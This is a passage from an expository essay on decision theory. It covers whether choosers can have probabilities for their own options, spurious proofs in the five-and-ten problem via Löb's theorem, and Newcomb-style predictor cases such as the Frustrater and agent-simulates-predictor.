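Rabinowicz uses the prices $10 and $4 to reconstruct Spohn's argument, and the same reasoning applies to the $95 ticket. A person betting on rain compares the price with the chance of winning. The diner can make the ticket win, so she looks only at the profit. She refuses one ticket at a rate of 0.67 but accepts another at the much worse rate of 0.95. She therefore has no single betting rate, so if a probability is a betting rate, she has no probability for ordering red.

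Rabinowicz objects that the diner has to be certain she will order red once she has bought the ticket. She might buy it and then order white out of habit, so to be certain, she would have to be sure that she will act rationally. But if she were sure of that and had worked out which wine was best, she would be certain of her choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

The argument works without this certainty, as long as the offer of a ticket makes her more likely to order red, because her response then doesn't measure the probability she had before the offer. But the same is true of a ticket on next week's wine, for which Levi allows her a probability. Rabinowicz considers an odd way to tell the cases apart, a ticket that the buyer forgets as soon as she has bought it. A forgotten ticket could not influence next week's order, but if she buys the ticket and orders the wine at the same moment,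 she has no time to forget.

He therefore grants that ordinary bets cannot measure the probability of a present option, and concludes that bets are sometimes a bad measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends the same conclusion with an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he pictures himself still awake and panicking at 5 a.m. The bet would change his chance of sleeping, but it doesn't follow that he had no opinion before anyone offered it.

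Rabinowicz designs a bet that would not distort the choice. The diner agrees to trade a ticket that costs C and pays S if she orders red, without any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If her probability of ordering red is p, buying is worth pS − C on average and selling is worth C − pS. One of these is negative unless pS = C. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she therefore accepts only when C/S equals her probability. The bet gives her no reason to order red, because she might turn out to be the seller. The method works only if she has no idea which side she will take. If she thought both sides equally likely, the two averages would cancel at every price, and nobody could infer p from her answer. Rabinowicz admits that such ignorance is rare, so he offers the bet as a link in principle between bets and probabilities, not as a practical test.

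### Levi's argument about empty advice

Levi treats the bet and the act as a single choice. The diner prefers white, so she would be willing to order white and pay $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if she does, since the ticket would then cost her nothing. That suggests a betting rate of 1 for white and 0 for red. But on Levi's view, something you are certain you won't do is not one of your options. Only the best options would then count as options, so the advice to choose the best would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this problem by denying that the diner has probabilities for her options.

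Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do each alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, if the diner might still order red and lose her dollar, she has no reason to buy a ticket that can't make a profit.

Hájek questions nearly every other step. A rational person need not be certain of being rational, since the evidence for it usually leaves a little doubt. Even a person who is certain to choose the best option may have to deliberate to find out which one it is, and until then several remain possible. If she saw the answer instantly, she would have no need to deliberate. And someone can be certain not to do a thing while being able to do it. Hájek imagines a restaurant that also serves shots of petrol, which he could order but won't.

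That last reply seems the most important for the "what if" strategy. The strategy's list of options has to include what the chooser is able to do, even actions it believes it won't take.

### Would the probabilities be any use?

Spohn also has a simpler argument, which he thinks explains why the strong thesis is appealing. People choose the option they like best, however probable it is. Probabilities for options therefore play no part in the decision, and we have no reason to suppose people have them.

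The philosopher James Joyce, whom Askell quotes, accepts that they do no work in evaluating options but sees no reason to ban them. On his account, the value of an act A is

Σ P(S ‖ A) × u(A, S),

where the sum covers every state S the world might be in, P(S ‖ A) is the probability of S given that the chooser performs A, and u is how good the result would be. The probability of A itself does not appear. Suppose the diner has a 20 per cent chance of ordering red and an 18 per cent chance of ordering and enjoying it. Her chance of enjoying it if she orders it is 0.18/0.20, or 90 per cent. If those chances were 2 per cent and 1.8 per cent instead, the answer would still be 90 per cent. Joyce says that the act probabilities "wash out", so nobody can use "I will probably do this" as a reason for doing it. He regards that inference as always fallacious.

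Askell gives Bob as an exception. If he enjoys defying predictions, including his own, his belief that he will probably have tea is a reason to have coffee. That probability still doesn't affect the weights in Joyce's sum, but it affects how much Bob would enjoy each drink. This reasoning may leave Bob unable to settle on a drink, but it isn't obviously a fallacy, since he does want to surprise himself.

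A chooser's probabilities for its own options can also be useful in more ordinary ways. Rabinowicz suggests that they help people divide their attention, because an option they will almost certainly reject deserves little thought. Hájek imagines a long decision between two job offers, during which one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. You would naturally say that you have become more likely to take that job, although you are still deliberating. He also points to a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which deliberation consists mostly of changing these probabilities. The chooser starts with a probability for each option, uses them to calculate how well it currently expects to do, and raises the probability of every option that would do better. It repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

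Hájek argues that denying people probabilities for their own choices while they deliberate would also have odd side effects. He supposes that he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either. These probabilities would also have to disappear when he began to deliberate and return when he finished, even if he received no new evidence at either moment.

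Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that people often lack a probability in this way. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but no other number is available yet. An airport arrivals board is in a similar state while its flaps are spinning. If deliberation is also a kind of updating, a gap in the middle of it is not a problem.

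Someone could reply that Marple still has the figure of 75 per cent in her memory, marked as under review. Liu and Price agree, and say that much of the dispute is about whether to call such a record a probability. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* supports this reading. It argues that the strong thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by how they show up in behaviour, but fails under a trivial extension of the same model, and that Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on how he uses words such as "intention" and "belief".

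Liu and Price still think the thesis has a core of truth, which they trace to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than into your own mind. If someone asks which wine you will order, you normally answer by considering which wine to order. That explains why the waiter can have a forecast while you have none, even though you know more about yourself than the waiter does. But people sometimes have another way to answer the question.

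### Certain of a decision you haven't made

In a reply to Hájek, Vavova states the thesis as a claim about what people may take into account while deliberating, so it concerns using a forecast, not merely having one. White rejects a complete ban on using forecasts. Hieronymi goes further in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, and argues that even being certain what you will decide need not prevent you from making the decision.

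She separates the factual question of whether you will go for a walk, which you answer with evidence, from the practical question of whether to go, which you answer with reasons for and against walking. Answering one does not answer the other. If neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to walk at lunchtime, you may confidently predict the walk, but you will still have to decide to take it.

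Many philosophers infer that the two questions belong to separate points of view, and that you have to leave one to take up the other. Hieronymi thinks this goes too far. In one of her examples, she pays the neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7.30 every morning. One morning she sees the dreary weather and decides to stay on the couch, but is still confident that they will somehow change her mind. At 7.30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk," and she makes this decision without ever having to lose that confidence.

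A more ordinary example is deciding whether to adopt a child. Your best friend is sure you will, and you trust your friend's judgement so completely that you are sure too. But you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to appreciate those reasons, your confidence in the forecast should grow.

Hieronymi argues that people who say you can't decide something you regard as settled are confusing certainty with powerlessness. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness and no way to affect whether it develops. The outcome is uncertain, but the person has nothing to decide. In the adoption case, you are certain of the outcome, but it still depends on your decision, and you are certain of it partly because you are certain what you will decide. Hieronymi thinks a problem arises only when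 the forecast and your reasons disagree, as they do for Professor Procrastinate.

Her examples show that a chooser can know its choice in advance if the forecast comes true when the chooser believes it. This fails for Bob, who defies whatever he believes he will do. The examples also indicate that a chooser must not treat knowledge of its choice as evidence about the alternatives. For instance, you can't infer how life would go if you didn't adopt the child from being certain that you will. A program can make this mistake, though people seldom do.

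### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing choosers that are part of the world they act on, describes a program designed to get as much money as possible, which must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. A second, very simple program represents the rest of the universe and pays out whatever the chooser takes. The chooser has access to the code of both programs, using a trick that lets a program contain its own code.

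The chooser spends a set time searching for a proof of any statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is more than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5, even though a statement that favours the $5 seems to be false and therefore impossible to prove. Part of the reason is that, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is therefore true of anyone who does not take the $10.

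The rest of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems (sets of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive proofs) that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement S, if the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because trusting a proof seems to commit you to very little, so we might expect the system to be able to prove the conditional for every statement, including false ones.

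The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then S is true."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove what L states. It can also check the proof, and so prove that L has one. Putting the two together, it can prove S.
2. So if L has a proof, S has one too. The system can go through this reasoning itself, so it can prove that this is the case.
3. We assumed that the system can prove that S is true if S has a proof. Together with step 2, this lets it prove that S is true if L has a proof.
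4. But that is exactly what L states, so L now has a proof. By step 1, S has one as well.

In the five-and-ten problem, let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The half of S about the $5 is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
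3. The half about the $10 is true as well, because the program does not take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can follow this reasoning, because it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is logically correct, and everything the program proves is true. Its mistake is to use a statement as a forecast of what it would get by taking the $10, when the statement is true only because it won't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More time to think doesn't help, because the extra time lets the program find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the $10 and so gets no data on what it would have received.

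The design favours the $5 in one respect, since the program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to and then takes the action with the better result. The outcome then depends on the order in which the program searches the proofs.

When the survey first appeared online as *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a reader objected that a person would take the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied in the discussion there that people can have equally absurd beliefs about options they reject. If you know that you will take the $10, you may find it hard to imagine taking the $5 unless, say, you had gone blind. That belief does no harm because you are rejecting the worse option, whereas the program has the same sort of belief about the better one.

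### The same fault with probabilities

A chooser that uses probabilities instead of proofs can get stuck in a similar way. The usual formula for the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

Joyce's act probabilities cancel out of this fraction as long as they are above zero. But if the program is certain that it won't take the $10, then P(A) = 0 and P(B and A) = 0, so the probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. The program might then stop with an error. If it is programmed to treat undefined values as 0, it assigns the $10 a value of 0 and takes the $5, which confirms its belief that it wouldn't take the $10.

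The old debate about deliberation bears on this problem. A program that obeyed Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis would never give an option a probability of 0, so it would never divide by 0. Levi's version gives less protection, since it lets an option with probability 0 remain a serious possibility. A program that obeyed the strong thesis would have no P(A) to divide by, and would need to get P(B | A) in some other way. Rabinowicz points out that this is coherent, because someone can have probabilities for what would follow from each act without having any for the acts themselves. Hájek rejects the strong thesis but also wants to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the fraction.

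Either change removes the error message, but neither determines what the missing number should be. A program could still give the $10 a score of 0 as one of its basic conditional probabilities, and then never take the $10, which would correct the score.

### Acting against any proof of one's own act

One repair is to have the program, before comparing its options, look for a proof of which one it will take. If it finds a proof, it takes a different option. Researchers call this the chicken rule, because the program in effect plays chicken with the universe.

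The rule works because the program can always prove the true statement "If I take the $10, I get $10" by reading the code that pays it. Suppose it could also prove "If I take the $10, I get $0." It can't get both amounts, so the two statements would prove that it doesn't take the $10 and must take the $5. The rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false. A system that proves only true statements can't do this, so it has no proof that taking the $10 pays $0. The program is left with correct statements about both notes and takes the $10. A commenter on *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* describes the rule as a way for a program to keep itself from working out facts about its own behaviour.

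The drawback is that a program following the rule can't prove what it is about to do, even when the knowledge would be harmless or useful, as it is for Hieronymi's walker. Other programs can still forecast what it will do.

The rule also depends on the program detecting every proof of its own act. Garrabrant gives the example of an incomplete search that never finds a proof of "I take the $5" but finds one of "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2." The rule doesn't respond to the longer statement, so the program could still use it to complete the circular argument through Löb's theorem. Errors are even more dangerous. If a faulty axiom let a robot prove that it would stay away from a cliff, the rule would make it go over the edge.

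### Exploring at random

The chooser can also take each option with some small probability, regardless of its estimate of that option's value. No option then has a probability of 0, and the program occasionally takes the $10 and observes the result. The delivery robot could use the same method to discover that its shortcut was worth taking.

Random choices can also block the spurious proof. In the discussion under *Decision Theory*, a commenter called Gurkenglas considers a program that almost always takes the option it prefers but sometimes takes the other. Suppose it prefers the $5 and takes the $10 one time in a hundred. If the $10 brought nothing, the program would average 0.99 × $5 = $4.95. In fact it averages $4.95 + 0.01 × $10 = $5.05. The spurious statement now implies a false value for an average the program can calculate, so the statement no longer makes itself true.

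Garrabrant objects that real agents cannot be reset. A program that explores forever will eventually try something irreversible, such as switching itself off. If it takes a fatal option once in 1,000 decisions on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within its first 1,000. Exploring less often delays this but slows the program's learning.

His other objection is that trying an act at random can have a different result from choosing it. Suppose two agents run the same program, each must take a $5 or a $10 note, and both get nothing if they take different notes. They normally take the $5, and each explores using its own random numbers. When one tries the $10, the other has almost always taken the $5, so both get nothing. The agents learn that the $10 is worthless, although each would get $10 if the program always took it.

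An agent could reduce the danger by exploring extremely rarely and learning the rest from simulations in which its random numbers came out differently. Garrabrant says this works only if the agent's surroundings don't also react to what it does in those simulations. Gurkenglas suggests making the chance of exploring greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent never explores but still avoids dividing by zero. Garrabrant replies that this amounts to giving the agent a built-in way to intervene on its own action.

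### Supposing an act by intervention

The program can take the code that represents the universe and replace the part that calculates its own choice with "$10". The code then pays out $10. With "$5" in the same place, it pays out $5, so the program takes the $10. This is the second step of the "what if" strategy, which gives the simulation an act as a fixed input. Even if the program is certain which note it will take, the result doesn't change, because the simulation no longer contains the calculation that would lead it to take that note.

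This is the best repair for the original problem, and it needs neither ignorance nor risky experiments, but someone has to know where to cut. In the five-and-ten problem, the choice enters the universe at one labelled place. Winfield's robots were almost as simple, because their choices affected the arena only through their wheels. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings may have no clear boundary. Its calculations also use power and give off heat, and other people may be able to read its code.

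The cut is hardest to place when the world contains the same calculation twice. In the earlier example, two agents get nothing if they take different notes. When both are about to take the $5, one of them might simulate taking the $10 instead. If it replaces only its own choice with "$10", the notes differ in the simulation and it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. If it replaces the choice in both places, each agent gets $10 in the simulation, so it takes the $10. The code and the agents' goals are the same in both simulations. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether an agent thinks it controls one copy or both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

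## What happens when someone else is predicting the choice?

If a predictor forecasts a choice by simulating the chooser, the same calculation runs in both the chooser and the predictor. A "what if" simulation can change the result in one place or in both. That difference is worth almost a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the chooser would take that box alone. The chooser knows all this except what the predictor forecast.

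### Two readings of "what if I take one box?"

A simulation can hold the forecast fixed, so that the opaque box has the same contents whichever option the chooser tests. If q is the chance that the box contains $1,000,000, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000q on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

Alternatively, the simulation can let the forecast vary with the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is then worth an average of $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. On this reading, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

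Causal decision theory holds the forecast fixed, because the choice can't affect something that happened yesterday, while evidential decision theory lets the forecast vary, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. In English, "what would happen if" questions can be read either way. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that if the box is empty, the natural answer to "What would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. But he accepts that with a highly reliable predictor, we can also hear the question in a "backtracking" sense, in which you would have found a million.

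Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one argument against causal decision theory, which is that its followers tend to leave with less money. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reply that the comparison is unfair. People who take one box nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,000. The people who take one box had more money available, and Spencer and Wells think they chose badly. Schwarz adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those people do better in this case, so which disposition earns more depends on what the predictor rewards.

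A simulation should hold fixed only what the act doesn't affect. In another of Spencer and Wells's examples, an extortionist will smash a driver's windscreen unless she pays $10. Her payment determines whether the windscreen is smashed, so she shouldn't hold its condition fixed when she compares paying with refusing. If she did, refusing would look better whether the windscreen was broken or intact, because she would keep the $10.

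Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defends the causal reading with a case in which the choice doesn't affect how much money is in the box you take. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, contain the same amount. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor forecast that you would take Lefty, and $10 if it forecast Righty. An evidential chooser would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. If Lefty costs $80, a friend who can see $100 in each box would think you were wasting $80, because Righty is free and contains the same amount. Gallow concludes that the chooser controls only the evidence about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't end the dispute, because if the predictor is right, people who pay for Lefty leave with $20 and people who take Righty leave with $10.

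Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that neither choice is right. In his view, the chooser is playing a disguised game against itself, because working out what the predictor forecast means working out its own decision, which depends on that forecast. The same regress stalled the computer in the domino room, and the "what if" strategy avoids it on both readings by taking the act as given. Newcomb's problem contains no contradiction, because whether the chooser takes one box or both, a forecast of that choice is right.

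### When the chooser is the contrarian

A contradiction becomes possible if the large box is transparent too. The chooser can then see whether it contains the million, and so can react to the forecast as if it had been announced.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers a chooser that takes both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that the chooser will take one box, it fills the large box, and the chooser takes both. If it forecasts that the chooser will take both, it leaves the large box empty, and the chooser takes one. Both forecasts are wrong, so no predictor can follow the rule "fill the box if and only if the chooser will take one box" for every possible chooser.

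The predictor can avoid this problem by instead forecasting what the chooser would do on seeing a full box, and filling the box if the chooser would take only one box. It can always make this conditional forecast because its simulation of the chooser takes the full box as given. In effect, the predictor uses the "what if" strategy on the chooser.

A chooser's policy specifies an action for each of the two situations, so there are four policies. Under the original rule, they correspond to the four response rules of the two-bulb device.

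| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Correct forecasts under the original rule | Result under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | "one" only | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | "both" only | Empty, $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | either | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | neither | Empty, $0 |

Under the repaired rule, the contrarian in the last row finds an empty box, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The predictor still hasn't made a mistake, because it forecast what the chooser would do on seeing a full box, and the chooser never saw one.

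A chooser that looks first and then simulates each option will take both boxes. Taking both gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the large box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The predictor foresees this, so the large box is empty. A chooser that compares policies before looking would pick one that takes only the large box when it is full. To get the million, it has to follow that policy even when it can see the extra $1,000.

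Arbital adds that the predictor must have some chance of being wrong. If the predictor were perfect, taking both boxes after seeing a full one would be impossible. An evidential chooser considering that option would divide by a probability of zero, as the program with the $5 and $10 notes did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose functional decision theory, under which the chooser should take one box even when it can see the million. The chooser supposes that the theory itself gives a different recommendation, rather than that it performs a different act. This changes the result everywhere the calculation runs, including in the predictor's forecast.

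Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal, objects that what the box would have contained is irrelevant once you can see the money. He compares taking it into account to refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, even though you already have been. He also notes that a calculation has only one possible result, so supposing a different one means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. The theory needs a way to block this, which the paper lists as an open problem.

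Schwarz's first objection is about the choice in front of the box rather than the earlier choice of policy, which the table covers. He grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should consider how others will treat an agent of that kind. He adds that the best design depends on the world the agent will live in.

### When a correct forecast hurts the chooser

The next two predictors use a correct forecast against the chooser. Gallow retells Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. You must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable, and your choice no longer affects where he is.

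Suppose surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, and Death is never wrong. If the simulation holds Death's location fixed, going to Aleppo is worth the probability that he is in Damascus, which equals the probability that you will go to Damascus. The more you expect to go to one city, the better the other looks. If you are 70 per cent sure you will go to Aleppo, Aleppo scores 0.3 and Damascus 0.7, so under causal decision theory you should go to Damascus. Once you realise that you now intend to go to Damascus, Aleppo scores higher, so you are acting as a threshold device that responds to its own forecast.

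Evidential decision theory assigns both cities a value of 0, since Death will be in whichever one you choose. Its advice is stable, but it doesn't account for one of the cities being safe.

Gallow contrasts this with a case where a fairy godmother leaves cake in the city she predicts you will visit. The more you expect to go to a city, the better it looks, so causal decision theory recommends whichever city you already expect to choose. Gallow thinks the recommendation should not depend on your forecast of your own choice in either case. But he also thinks the theory's scores get something right, because someone walking to Aleppo to meet Death should believe that going to Damascus would have saved them.

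Spencer and Wells make the problem worse by adding a safe option. Their predictor, the Frustrater, lets you take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. If the Frustrater forecast that you would take A, the whole $100 is in B, and vice versa. If it forecast that you would take the envelope, each box contains $50.

| Choice | Forecast was "A" | Forecast was "B" | Forecast was "envelope" |
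|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes contain $100 in total, whatever the forecast was. If the simulation holds the forecast fixed, the average values of A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. The envelope is worth only $40, so causal decision theory doesn't recommend it, whatever the chooser believes about the forecast. But anyone who takes a box gets nothing if the forecast was right.

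Suppose that when the Frustrater is wrong, it is equally likely to have forecast either of the other two options. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, taking a box yields $7.50 on average. The envelope is better as long as the Frustrater is right more than about 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent it would achieve by guessing among the three options.

Spencer and Wells give a realistic version without a predictor. A commuter can take one of two highways or a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, because commuters think alike and most pick the same highway. Whichever highway looks better to this commuter probably looks better to the others too, so the ferry is a sensible choice.

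### Ways to choose against the Frustrater

Some philosophers recommend ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best, with the forecast held fixed, once you suppose you have made them. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but no option is ratifiable against the Frustrater. If you take either box, the money is probably in the other one. If you take the envelope, each box probably holds $50, which is more than the $40 in the envelope.

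A strict rule against unratifiable choices would therefore forbid all three options. A softer rule forbids unratifiable choices only when some option is ratifiable, and otherwise uses another method, such as the evidential scores, which favour the envelope. Spencer and Wells reject this rule too, using an example from Skyrms with three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor forecast J, then J holds $1 and the others are empty. If it forecast K, then K holds $9, L holds $10 and J is empty. If it forecast L, the amounts in K and L are swapped. Only J is ratifiable, so the rule recommends J, for about $1, even though either of the other shells would probably bring $9.

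The second proposal is to keep deliberating, as in Skyrms's model, until the chooser's probabilities for its own options stop changing. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes a version in which the chooser also updates its probabilities for the forecast in every round. In Death in Damascus, this process settles when the chooser thinks it is equally likely to go to either city, and both then look equally good. Against the Frustrater, the chooser always values the envelope less than at least one of the boxes, so its probability of taking the envelope falls to zero. It ends up evenly divided between A and B and values each at $50, but a reliable Frustrater will have put the money in the box it doesn't take.

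Being 50 per cent sure of taking A is different from tossing a coin to decide. Suppose the chooser tosses a coin between A and B, and the Frustrater can't foresee how it lands. If the forecast was "A" or "B", the chooser has an even chance of $100, and if it was "envelope", the chooser gets $50 for certain. Tossing the coin is worth $50 on average whatever the forecast was, which is more than the envelope contains. Spencer and Wells rule this out by assuming that the chooser can't randomise, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes people who do. The case for the envelope therefore depends on the chooser being predictable.

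In another of their cases, the chooser can make itself less predictable by switching hands. It presses a white or a black button to open the matching box, and a predictor has put $100 in the box it thinks the chooser won't open. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only 50 per cent of left-handed ones. With the forecast held fixed, using the right hand always adds $5. But right-handers get $15 on average and left-handers get $50. Spencer and Wells recommend the left hand, although they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In this case, the left-handers don't do better because they had more money to choose from, since every room contains $105.

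Their deeper reason is that a chooser facing the Frustrater can't use the causal score to guide its choice. In Newcomb's problem, someone can know that they will take both boxes and also know that this scores highest with the forecast held fixed. Against the Frustrater, nobody can know both that they will take an option and that it scores highest, because becoming confident of taking A makes B look better. Spencer and Wells conclude that rationality can't require the chooser to maximise the causal score. This explains why the causal score might be the wrong one to use, but to recommend the envelope they also need another score, which they leave to a separate paper.

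Spencer's argument in *An argument against causal decision theory* doesn't rely on intuitions about the envelope. A person must enter Room 1, where they get $35, or Room 2, where they face the Frustrater. Entering Room 2 and taking the envelope would bring $40 for certain. But someone who knows that they follow causal decision theory expects to take a box in Room 2 and find it empty, so they choose Room 1. Spencer thinks this is sensible protection against their own later choice, as it is for Professor Procrastinate. He argues that a perfectly rational agent would never need such protection, so causal decision theory can't be the correct account of rationality.

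Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* gives a more expensive example. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and someone has already used a brain scan to forecast which box you will end up taking. You can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. An agent who follows causal decision theory declines the $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

Solomon thinks that a chooser who follows causal decision theory can take the envelope if they dislike risk. His method gives less weight to uncertain gains by replacing the probability p of getting at least a given amount with p². Suppose the chooser gives the forecasts "A" and "B" a 25 per cent chance each and "envelope" 50 per cent. A box then has a 75 per cent chance of containing at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of containing $100. Its score is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, which is less than the envelope's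 40.

This works only while the chooser doubts that it will take the envelope. Once it is sure, it expects to find $50 in each box, with no risk, so it prefers a box again. Under Solomon's formula, a chooser that treats A and B alike and keeps deliberating settles at a probability of about 77 per cent for taking the envelope, where all three options score equally. A risk-averse chooser may therefore take the envelope but doesn't have to. Solomon doesn't regard that as a defect, because the argument that the envelope is always better relies on treating the choice as evidence of the forecast, which causal decision theorists already reject.

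Many people want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope from the Frustrater, but causal decision theory recommends only the first choice and evidential decision theory only the second. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer show how hard it is to combine the two choices. They double the money in the Frustrater's boxes to $200 and let the chooser take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it forecast that the chooser would pay.

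If both predictors are perfect and the forecasts vary with the act, a box is worth nothing, the free envelope is worth $40 and the paid envelope is worth $60. If the forecasts are held fixed, the free envelope beats the paid one by $20, but one of the boxes beats the free envelope by at least $60. No weighted average of the two scores ranks the free envelope first, yet Borchert and Spencer think anyone who shares both intuitions should take the free envelope. The case also counts against two theories designed partly to respect both intuitions, since Gallow's theory recommends a box and Spencer's recommends the paid envelope.

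### When the chooser can out-compute the predictor

So far, the opaque box has hidden the forecast from the chooser. A fast enough chooser could work it out by repeating the predictor's calculation, as Scriven's avoider did, but in Newcomb's problem doing so can cost the chooser almost a million dollars. Gary Drescher, who described choice machines, proposed this difficulty, called "agent simulates predictor", on a decision theory mailing list in 2010. A user called cousin_it posted it online with Drescher's permission in 2011, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects later discussions.

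Suppose the predictor can take a million steps and the chooser a billion. The predictor can't run the chooser's program to the end, but it can read the code and reason about it:

1. The code shows that the chooser will work out the forecast, treat the contents of the box as settled, and take whichever option pays more.
2. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so the predictor forecasts "both" and leaves the opaque box empty.
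3. The chooser repeats this reasoning, learns that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

An evidential chooser limited to a thousand steps of computation would do better. It couldn't compute the forecast, so it would treat its choice as evidence of what the predictor did and take one box. If the predictor foresaw this, the box would contain the million. With a billion steps, the same chooser would know the forecast before choosing, so its choice would give it no further evidence about the box's contents, just as if the box were transparent.

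*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version of the problem in which the chooser and the predictor each rely on a proof system. The chooser's system proves that taking one box would pay nothing, but doesn't prove that it would pay a million. This resembles the spurious proof about the $10 note, since the claim is true only because the chooser won't take one box. The chooser's system also can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, and someone could use this limitation to defend taking both boxes.

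The chooser can use its extra computing power to make the predictor wrong, but it gains from this only if the forecast was "one box". If the forecast was "both", defying it means taking a single empty box. A better plan is to commit to taking one box before working out the forecast, and early enough for the predictor to see the commitment in the chooser's code. The chooser could then use its computing power however it liked, as long as learning the forecast didn't change its mind. Not calculating the forecast at all would also work, if the predictor could tell.

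### Deciding with news from the future

A chooser might learn what will actually happen instead of calculating what a predictor thinks will happen. Gallow calls information caused by future events "foreknowledge", and imagines getting it from an oracle that sees the future as we remember the past. He claims only that a rational person could take the possibility of such oracles seriously, not that they exist.

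In one of Gallow's cases, someone offers you a $50 ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. If your simulation tosses the coin afresh, you have an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $50. Buying the ticket then looks worthwhile, with an average gain of $25, even though you know that the ticket will lose. Gallow proposes holding fixed everything that your choice doesn't affect, including chance events that have not happened yet. The simulated coin then lands tails whether or not you buy the ticket, so buying it loses $50.

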